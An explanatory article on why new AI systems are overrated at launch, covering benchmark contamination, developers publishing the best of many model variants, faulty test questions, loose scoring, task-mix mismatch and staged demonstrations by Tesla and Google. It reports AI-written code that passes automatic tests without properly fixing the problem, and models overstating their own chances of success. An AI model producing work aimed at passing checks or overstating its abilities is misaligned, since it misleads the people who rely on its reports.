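# Why new AI systems are overrated when they are first deployed

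## What it means to overestimate an AI system

Companies release artificial intelligence (AI) systems with claims about what they can do. A carmaker might state that its driver-assistance software can keep a car in its lane on the motorway. The developer of a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, might publish the model's scores on tests of law, medicine or programming. People decide whether to buy, approve or rely on a new system largely based on such claims, because there is little other evidence at launch. In many documented cases, the system then did worse in ordinary use than the claims implied.

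### Claims and performance

A capability claim is an explicit or implied statement of how well a system does a kind of task under given conditions. "This detector classifies 98% of texts correctly" is an explicit claim. Implied claims are harder to identify. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), they include whatever a system's interface and the decision practices around it convey. For example, a risk score displayed to two decimal places suggests a precision that perhaps nobody has tested.

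Claims about AI also tend to lose their conditions as they are passed on. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts make claims about AI as a class, although the researchers had tested a specific model in a specific configuration. A clinician who reads that LLMs fail at interpreting heart traces cannot tell which model failed, or with which settings. Such a claim is nearly untestable, whether it is positive or negative about AI.

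Deployed performance is how well the system does in actual use, with its real tasks, settings and users. Health researchers have long made a similar distinction between efficacy, a treatment's effect in ideal experimental settings, and effectiveness, its effect in practice. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) applies this distinction to software, where efficacy tests check whether a tool can work and effectiveness tests check whether it makes a difference when people use it. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between results in optimised test conditions and outcomes with real people.

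Overestimation, then, is a capability claim or belief that exceeds deployed performance. For a given launch *i*, with *c* for the claimed level and *d* for the deployed one, the error is

*eᵢ = cᵢ − dᵢ*

and a positive error means that someone overestimated the system. The subtraction only makes sense if both terms measure the same thing, and often they do not. Microsoft advertised an average of five minutes saved per patient encounter for an AI tool that drafts clinical notes. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, sets this against studies of such tools that measured savings of under a minute per patient or per note. But the advertised figure referred to the clinician's wider workflow, and the studies timed only work on documentation. Some of the apparent four-minute error is therefore a difference in what people measured.

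The same caution applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark score describes performance on those tasks. Treating it as a capability claim about other tasks is an inference, even if it may look like a measurement, as Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position*. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends asking which claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and on what assumptions, before asking how high the score was.

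### When the error is systematic

One bad launch proves little about launches in general. Overestimation is systematic if estimates exceed actual performance on average across many launches, by more than chance would explain. Unbiased people also misjudge new systems, but they overrate some and underrate others, so their errors roughly cancel over many launches.

The best model for such a test is *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002), which compared estimated with actual costs in 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. If the estimates had been unbiased, the errors would have been spread symmetrically around zero. Instead, costs overran in 86% of the projects, and overruns were larger than underruns. The average project cost 28% more than its estimate. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, which for a sample of this size puts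 the average more than eleven standard errors above zero.

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors used the estimate that decision makers had when they decided to build and ignored later, better ones. This choice of starting point matters for AI too. Project promoters object that early estimates are bound to be rough, but roughness alone would produce errors in both directions. Likewise, the novelty of an AI system can explain why claims about it are wrong, but it cannot by itself explain why they would be too high.

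Nobody has assembled a comparable sample of AI launches. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, describe 28 deployments in which systems tested well but disappointed in use, and call the pattern systematic. The cases show that the problem recurs in several fields, but they cannot be used to estimate the average gap across all launches. They were chosen to illustrate the gap, so their average would be above zero whatever the overall average is.

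Lobentanzer's review draws on controlled trials and independent validations, which are individually much stronger evidence. In a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers expected AI tools to cut their working time by 24% on 246 tasks in their own projects, but the tools lengthened it by 19%. The review also includes an exception, in which programmers underestimated the benefit. Those who used GitHub's Copilot assistant on one small, self-contained task finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%. Because people err in both directions, evidence of a systematic error has to come from the average error.

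### Ceiling and floor

Much overestimation comes from confusing the best a system can do with what it does every time. A high jumper may have a personal best of two metres, set on a dry day at the third attempt, but can be relied on to clear only 1.75 metres in any weather. Two metres is the jumper's ceiling and 1.75 metres is the floor. A selector should look at the ceiling if one spectacular jump is needed, but at the floor if the result has to be safe.

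*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses an idealised version of this athlete, who clears every bar up to two metres and fails at every higher one, so the ceiling and floor are the same. A coach who knows that height can predict the next jump far better than one who knows only that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts. Similarly, a weaker system that fails on recognisable kinds of task can be easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails unpredictably.

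For current language models, the ceiling and the floor are some way apart. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, each written in four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. These figures are probably lower than they would be on everyday requests, because the researchers built the questions from prompts that at least one leading model had already got wrong. The gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 percentage points in the most consistent model to 80.1 in the least consistent.

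### Developer, certifier and user

Three parties form beliefs about a system before it has a track record. The developer builds and usually sells it. The certifier, such as a vehicle authority or a medical-device regulator, approves, clears or vouches for it. The user puts it to work. Users include both the hospital that buys the software and the nurse who reads its alerts.

The developer sees the most evidence about a new system. Developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves, in part for legitimate commercial reasons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). But they have not seen the user's daily work. The certifier sees the file that the developer submits and the results of any tests it can run or demand. If the file contains only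 successes, a regulator cannot tell whether there were no failures or the developer didn't report them. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) notes that auditors and buyers face the same problem. The user sees advertising, a demonstration and perhaps a short trial, but knows best which tasks need to be done.

At launch, therefore, no single party has both pieces of information needed for the comparison. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* argues that providers should supply evidence of a system's capabilities and known limits, the deploying organisation should justify applying that evidence to its own setting, and an assessor should check that the evidence supports that use.

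Early deployment is the time from release until independent outcome data are plentiful enough to test the launch claims. Its length depends partly on the claim. About 400 independently scored tasks are enough to estimate a success rate of around 80% to within about four percentage points, and a busy office could collect them in weeks. A claim about accidents that happen once in millions of uses takes far longer to test. A system can also be widely adopted while still in early deployment. American hospitals had already widely adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, when researchers at one large academic health system checked it on 38,455 hospitalisations. Lobentanzer recounts that they found it considerably weaker than its developer had reported. Outcomes collected on last year's model are only indirect evidence about its replacement,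 so a product whose underlying model changes every few months may arguably never leave early deployment.

### Neighbouring errors

A person can easily overestimate an AI system on sale today while underestimating how much AI will improve over the next ten years, since these are separate judgments.

Overestimating a model also differs from the model's overconfidence in itself. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches outcomes, so that about 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, predicting a higher success rate on average than it achieved. In a second experiment, the researchers offered models a series of nine tasks, chosen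 so that the model could solve half of them. A model gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. Even after seeing their own failures, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. Such errors can mislead a user who trusts the model's stated confidence. But people can overestimate even a perfectly calibrated model, for instance if they never ask how sure it is, and they can judge an overconfident model correctly once they know its record.

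Fraud is the third concept close to overestimation, but it differs from error because the person making the claim knows it is false. The US Department of Justice charged the founder of nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors by inventing AI capabilities while staff covertly did the work. According to prosecutors quoted by SC Media, the founder knew that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and told employees to keep it secret. These are allegations, but if they are true, the investors overestimated the system and nobody at the top of the company did.

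A claim made without adequate evidence falls between honest error and fraud. Workado, a US company, advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The National Law Review reports that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content, which is little better than chance. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the model behind the tool had been trained or tuned to classify only academic writing. According to the Federal Register (2025), the complaint alleged that the accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked support for it when making it. The last charge depends on what evidence the company had, whether or not it believed the claim. The FTC's final order bars Workado from advertising the product's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.

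An average error above zero does not show which of these caused it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues thought deliberate misrepresentation best explained the cost overruns they studied, but conceded that they had not conclusively proved it.

### Taking a gap apart

Suppose a company launches a programming assistant and publishes a benchmark score of 80%. A customer reads this as a promise that the assistant will handle four in five of its staff's requests.

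| Step | Calculation | Success rate | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark score | | 80% | |
| Fresh tasks of the same kind | | 75% | 5 |
| A fifth of the passes prove unacceptable to a user | 0.8 × 75 | 60% | 15 |
| 30% of real tasks are of an unfamiliar kind, with 40% success | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 | 54% | 6 |

The customer has overestimated the assistant by 26 points, although the published score was accurate. More than half of the loss comes from the automatic test accepting work that a person would send back. The order of the steps changes the exact shares but not the total. If the customer removes the unacceptable passes first, the rate falls 16 points, from 80% to 64%, and moving to fresh tasks then lowers it by only 4 more.

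A fifth is a mild assumption. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had adopted). The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had a single attempt, with no chance to respond to comments as a human programmer would. METR therefore presents the result as a warning against reading scores naively, and does not infer a limit on what the models could do.

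An average such as 54% does not show two other parts of the gap. The first is rare, severe failure. If the assistant deletes a customer database once in 50,000 requests, its success rate barely changes, but the system may be unfit for the job. The second, which Mondal and Bhardwaj describe, is very poor results for one group of people despite a high average.

People can also overestimate an AI system by overlooking what users do with its output. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the results of a randomised trial in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong with a patient. The models named the condition in 95% of cases when given a complete description written by doctors, 83% when given descriptions in patients' own words, and 64% in back-and-forth conversation.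 The participants' own final answers were right 34% of the time, no better than those of people without a model. Raman and colleagues caution that the size of each drop depends on the order in which the assumptions are relaxed, and that the numbers may not generalise. A better benchmark could in principle expose the 31-point fall from 95% to 64%, but only a study of people using the system could have found the remaining 30 points, which were lost between the model's answer and the person's decision.

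## Why benchmark scores run ahead of performance in use

Benchmark optimism is the amount by which a benchmark score exceeds performance on the real tasks people take it to represent. The imaginary programming assistant above scored 80% on the benchmark and 54% at the customer's office, so its benchmark optimism was 26 points. Developers can raise a score more than they raise the model's ability by training on the test questions, building the model with the test in mind, or publishing the best of many results. A scoring rule that accepts work the user would reject also inflates scores. Faulty questions mostly lower scores, and a test whose mix of tasks differs from the user's can make the score too high or too low.

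Much of the evidence comes from programming, where a computer can mark answers by running the code. One widely used test is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before it was fixed. It then changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes tests that the model cannot see.

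### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or their answers. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench Verified, because the problems and their fixes are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each problem for 15 turns, looking for details they could know only from training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the description and the fix, including line numbers.

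Such recall proves that a model was exposed to the benchmark, but not how much the exposure raised its score. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced the parameter. If all 31 solutions came from training data, contamination added about six percentage points to the model's score. It may have helped with ordinary problems too. This help does not carry over to a customer's private code.

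Outsiders can rarely check what a developer trained on. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI. The two organisations kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI launched its o3 model, which it advertised partly on its FrontierMath results. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems, so outsiders had to trust it to keep the agreement.

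### Development aimed at the test

Even without using the test questions, a developer can train on material that closely resembles them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this can help on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. The researchers trained several versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of Arena-style requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little.

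The training improved the model, but mainly on the kinds of request that Arena visitors make. Users who treat its ArenaHard score as a measure of general ability will overestimate the model unless their own requests are similar.

Branford and Kraft report a common assumption that developers choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench problems. This practice is harder to document than contamination because it leaves no memorised answers as evidence.

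### The best of many variants

Developers usually finish with several versions of a model and have to pick one. If they pick the version with the highest benchmark score and publish that score, it will tend to be too high, even if no version was trained on the benchmark questions.

Suppose that ten variants are equally good, and that each would answer half of all questions of some kind correctly. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is

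√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.5 × 0.5/500) ≈ 0.0224,

or 2.24 percentage points. By luck, some variants will score above 50% and others below. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant will score about 53.4%. On fresh questions it would fall back to 50%.

| Equally good variants tested | Average lead of the best, in standard errors | Gain on a 500-question test |
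|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.5 points |

The calculation assumes that luck affects each variant's score independently, but variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which shrinks the gain. If their scores have a correlation of *ρ*, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the gain from 3.4 points to 2.4.

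Real variants also differ in quality, so the top scorer is usually both better and luckier than average. If true ability varies between variants as much as chance does, the top scorer of ten scores about 4.9 points above the average variant, and half of that lead reflects ability. It is therefore sensible to choose the top scorer, but a mistake to publish the score that decided the choice instead of testing the winner again on new questions.

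Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025. To test how much luck matters, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models in between. In March 2026, the best models of the top four companies were only 22 points apart, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, although ratings based on more votes are less noisy.

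The gain from testing larger numbers of variants is less certain. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. They also did not know how Meta's private variants had scored, so they could not say how much Llama 4 gained. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

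Stanford HAI reports that Meta disputed claims that it had used specialised variants to improve its rankings and might have trained on test data. But Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

### Faulty questions

Some test questions have wrong answer keys, missing information or broken marking. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve models in its comparison got wrong. One refers to a figure that the dataset does not contain, and in another the option marked correct is garbled. No clinician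 has reviewed the 107 questions, so some may simply be hard.

Published error rates for benchmarks can also be misleading. Stanford HAI reports that 42% of questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. However, its chart labels the figure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that proved to be faulty, so the rate for the whole test is probably much lower.

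OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a function named "get_annotation". Others checked for features that the description had left out. Faults like these mostly lower scores, because a model loses the mark for a correct answer. They cannot by themselves explain why scores run ahead of performance in use, but combined with contamination they can make a high score misleading.

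That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. That close to the limit, knowing what the hidden tests required gave a model a large advantage. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. In February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's page on its own runs of the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems were faulty, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

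The pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark. A model that passed only the sound problems would score at most about 70%, so models that reached 80% must have passed some broken ones, through good guesses, contamination or tests that accept incomplete solutions.

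### Scoring rules looser than the real standard

Tests that accept incomplete work were a relatively small problem in SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's AI-assisted review found them in 4.1% of the tasks, and its human reviewers found them in 9.4%. They can matter much more in other benchmarks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks, presumably because those tasks required leaving the bookings unchanged.

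Even thorough automatic tests check only whether code works. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to adopt, also care whether other people can read and maintain the code. The METR study measured how much this matters. Of the four maintainers in the study, two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

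The AI-written changes came from five models, and the 68% acceptance rate for human work is based on 47 changes. To adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For instance, a raw rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the automatic scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but with so few reviewers, some of that variation may come from differences between the reviewers rather than the projects.

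METR also estimated how long a task could be, in human working time, before a model's success rate fell to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the automatic tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are rougher because the benchmark's tasks do not vary much in length.

The maintainers recorded a main reason for each rejection:

- Poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions.
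- Damage to other parts of the project.
- Failure to fix the problem properly, even though the change had passed the tests.

The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without doing what they were mainly meant to do. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude models on code quality.

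The study has other limits besides the single attempt without feedback. METR expects that better instructions could resolve many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes as code already in their projects. If they did, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap too large. On the other hand, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which would normally count against a change.

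METR also found weak signs that the gap was growing in newer models. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, but this difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that led the field at release.

### A benchmark with the maintainers' standard

Cognition, which sells an AI programmer called Devin, built a benchmark to test whether a maintainer would accept an AI's code. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and marking criteria, spending about 40 hours on each task. By Cognition's own count, the benchmark accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro does.

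Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the FrontierCode benchmark in October. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, it gets a weighted score across all the criteria, which cover requirements that a good programmer would infer. For example, if a request describes a bug in one piece of code and a parallel piece has the same bug, the model should fix both.

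In Cognition's comparison of eight models, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra second with 42.8%, and Kimi K3 last with 17.7%. Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

If a model scores 49%, the share of its solutions that maintainers would accept is at least 49% and probably higher, because a solution can meet every blocking criterion and still lose points on others. The standard may also be stricter than the projects' own, since in 80% of the tasks Cognition's reference solution differs from the code that the project adopted. FrontierCode may therefore understate how much of a model's work is acceptable, whereas SWE-bench Verified overstated it. Outside scrutiny has been limited so far, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info".

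### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmarks usually give full credit for one correct answer, but many users need a correct answer every time. Suppose a model scores 97% on a benchmark. If its failures occur at random, it will get four tasks in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and twenty in a row only 54% of the time. If it always fails on the same recognisable 3% of tasks, a user who doesn't give it those tasks will see no failures.

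*Humanity's First Exam*, the test of easy questions described above, shows how much this choice of scoring rule matters. It contains 544 prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. When models had to succeed consistently, the five best scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of about 86%. When one success in several attempts was enough, all five scored 100%, so their failures were mostly lapses on tasks they could do. Kelly and colleagues also found that 73% of wrong answers across the benchmark involved visual perception, and that giving models more time to reason helped far less on visual tasks than on text.

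### An average over someone else's tasks

A buyer can also be misled by a benchmark with sound questions, strict marking and no contamination. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, starts from the observation that AI performance is uneven across tasks. A benchmark averages performance over one mix of tasks, while each organisation has a mix of its own. With *bₖ* for the share of task type *k* in the benchmark, *wₖ* for its share in the buyer's work and *fₖ* for the system's failure rate on it, the difference between the failure rate in use and the one on the benchmark is

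Σ (*wₖ* − *bₖ*) *fₖ*.

A system's benchmark score is higher than its performance in use when the buyer's work is weighted towards the tasks the system handles worst. For example, two companies might be considering the same programming assistant.

| Type of task | Success rate | Share of benchmark | Share at company A | Share at company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine fixes | 95% | 50% | 70% | 20% |
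| New features | 80% | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Changes to old, undocumented code | 40% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| **Average success rate** | | **83.5%** | **88.5%** | **63%** |

If they relied on the benchmark, company B would overestimate the assistant by 20.5 points and company A would underestimate it by 5. Gans stresses that such errors are predictable, not noise. Company B would overestimate the assistant by just as much if the benchmark had 100 times as many questions in the same mix.

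The example also shows that a different task mix does not always cause overestimation. Benchmarks would systematically overestimate AI only if they contained too many of the tasks it does well. This seems likely for automatically marked tests, which can include only tasks with a clear specification and a checkable answer. Cognition observes that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications, and that most coding benchmarks test this ability. Colleagues and customers tend to make vaguer requests. Benchmarks that select for questions models get wrong, such as *Humanity's Last Exam*, tend to contain too many tasks that AI does badly.

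Gans recommends that providers publish performance by task category, so that each organisation can weight the results to match its own work. The breakdown would also show where improvements help. If the assistant's success rate on old code rose from 40% to 60%, its benchmark score would rise by only 2 percentage points, but company B's success rate would rise by 10 percentage points. A developer who watches only the benchmark might neglect the improvement that company B needs most.

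Reweighting doesn't correct errors in the category scores. If contamination has inflated the 95% for routine fixes, the company's own average will also be too high. The categories also have to measure what their names suggest. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which just under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured the intended ability.

### Whether benchmarks still rank models

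Defenders of benchmarks often argue that buyers mostly need to know which model is better, and that inflated scores can still rank models correctly. If every score were 20 points too high, the ranking would stay the same. METR accepts this use and says its study is not an argument against comparing models by their benchmark scores.

All eight models in Cognition's comparison scored lower on FrontierCode 2.0 than on the previous version, 1.1, by between 9 and 26.5 points. But 24 of the 28 pairs of models stayed in the same order. Three of the four reversals involve Cognition's own model, SWE-2, which fell from third to sixth. Cognition had advertised SWE-2 with its version 1.1 score, which might suggest that it developed the model with that test in mind. However, Kimi K3, the model Cognition built SWE-2 from, lost about as many points, so the harder tasks may be enough to explain the drop.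 The two versions share a maker and a method, so their agreement on the order is weaker evidence for it than agreement with users' own results would be.

Rankings become much less informative when models score close to a test's maximum. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists seven models' results on two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. On version 2.1, the models scored between 81.5% and 92.8%, and SWE-2 came first, 1.4 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. On version 4, scores ranged from 7.6% to 57.9%, and SWE-2 was 28.5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. A buyer who saw only the version 2.1 scores would have picked the wrong model for difficult work and thought the choice hardly mattered.

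Developers also differ in how much contamination, training towards the test and private testing of variants inflate their scores, whereas the defence assumes that all scores are inflated by about the same amount. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test several variants and publish the best. Scores also depend on the test software. When Epoch AI upgraded the software through which models work on SWE-bench Verified, the same models scored significantly higher. Scores that two companies obtained with different software are therefore hard to compare. Stanford HAI also notes cases in which models did worse in independent tests than their developers had reported.

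A correct ranking is enough to choose between two assistants, but not to decide how closely to supervise the better one. A project's own maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests, and the project would have needed to know this before adopting changes based on the tests alone.

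## Selective demonstrations and developers' claims

Many buyers first see a new system do something impressive in a video or live demonstration. A demonstration proves that the system can succeed under the conditions shown, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the system succeeds, because the developer usually chooses which attempt the public sees.

Suppose a system succeeds at a task 30% of the time and its developer films ten independent attempts. The chance of getting at least one successful take is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A system that succeeds 90% of the time is practically certain to produce one, so someone who sees only the successful take can hardly tell the two systems apart.

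Statisticians express this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If the developer announces a single attempt in advance and it succeeds, the ratio is 0.9/0.3, which favours the better system by 3 to 1. If the developer picks a success from ten takes, the ratio is about 1/0.97, or 1.03 to 1. A viewer who initially thought the two systems equally likely should be 75% sure of the better one after the announced attempt, but only 51% sure after the selected take.

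| What the viewer learns | 90% system against 30% system |
|---|---|
| One success, with no other attempts | 3 to 1 |
| One success picked from ten takes | 1.03 to 1 |
| Ten successes in ten takes | 59,000 to 1 |
| Three successes in ten takes | 1 to 30,500 |

A developer who records ten takes of a demonstration and shows only the best gives viewers almost no evidence of how well the system works. Reporting how many of the ten succeeded would make the evidence almost conclusive.

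Even a selected success is some evidence that a system isn't hopeless. A system that succeeds 1% of the time has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But the chance rises to 63% with 100 attempts, and viewers rarely know how many attempts there were.

Showing a system at its best can still be useful. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. They argue that such results give early warning of abilities that may soon become widespread. They also caution that a one-off success can reveal little about a typical attempt, and advise researchers to report success rates alongside best cases where they can. Buyers go wrong when they treat a system's best performance in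 a demonstration as the minimum they can expect.

### Tesla's self-driving video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of one of its cars driving through California. It opened with text saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the video on Twitter with the words "Tesla drives itself".

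Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash about how his team had made a video promoting self-driving. According to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters story, the car followed a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto, with the help of 3D mapping. Drivers took control during test runs, and a test car hit a fence in Tesla's car park when the team tried to show the car parking itself with nobody inside. Elluswamy said the video did not show how Autopilot performed in the cars then on sale, and that the aim was "to portray what was possible to build into the system".

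Tesla's report to the California vehicle authority gives a rough idea of how often human drivers had to take over from its software in 2016. Harris, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, notes that Tesla reported 182 of these disengagements in 550 miles. Nearly all of them happened in four cars over one long weekend in October, "possibly during the filming of a promotional video". An article on the website of Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, states that Tesla drove 96% of the miles on three rainy days, mainly to film advertising footage.

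A self-driving system that needs help every few miles can still produce a film of a flawless drive. At one disengagement every three miles, a ten-mile drive would need no intervention only about 4% of the time if disengagements occurred at random. Over 550 miles, enough for 55 such drives, the chance that at least one would need no intervention is 87%. This calculation is only illustrative, because disengagements actually cluster in difficult places and companies count them differently.

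As Musk knew, customers also could not buy the software in the video, so they could not have used even an honest success rate for that drive to predict how their own cars would do on other roads. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023) reports from internal emails that he oversaw the video and dictated its opening text. In the emails, which Carscoops quotes, Musk told staff it was "fine to hardcode some of it" because it was a demo, and that Tesla would supply the production code in a later update. He added that he would tell the world "this is what the car *will* be able to do", not that it could do so on delivery. The published text was nevertheless in the present tense. Elsewhere, Tesla warned drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and it states on its website that its driver-assistance features "do not make the vehicle autonomous".

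### Google's Gemini video

Google introduced its Gemini model on 6 December 2023 with a video in which a person talks to the model while drawing, doing tricks and handling objects. Gemini appears to watch and answer aloud in real time. Google then confirmed to the BBC that it had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text".

The text prompts also gave the model more help than viewers could see. BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* compares several scenes with Google's own account of them:

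- In the video, Gemini works out what a rubber duck is made of after the person squeezes it. In fact, someone had typed that the duck squeaked.
- Gemini appears to follow a ball under three moving cups. Google had told it where the ball started and shown it still images that represented each swap.
- Asked for a game based on a world map, Gemini seems to invent one in which the player guesses a country from clues. Google's prompt had explained the game and given examples of a right and a wrong guess.

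Google's account came from *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a blog post published on the same day as the video. Chen prints many of the prompts and concedes that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right" when it has to track the ball, because swapping two empty cups sometimes confuses it. The video disclosed much less. According to *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* (Mon, 2024), a law firm's note, the video opened with a caption stating that sequences had been shortened. Viewers who expanded the video's description could also read that Google had reduced the delays. Neither notice mentioned still images or typed prompts.

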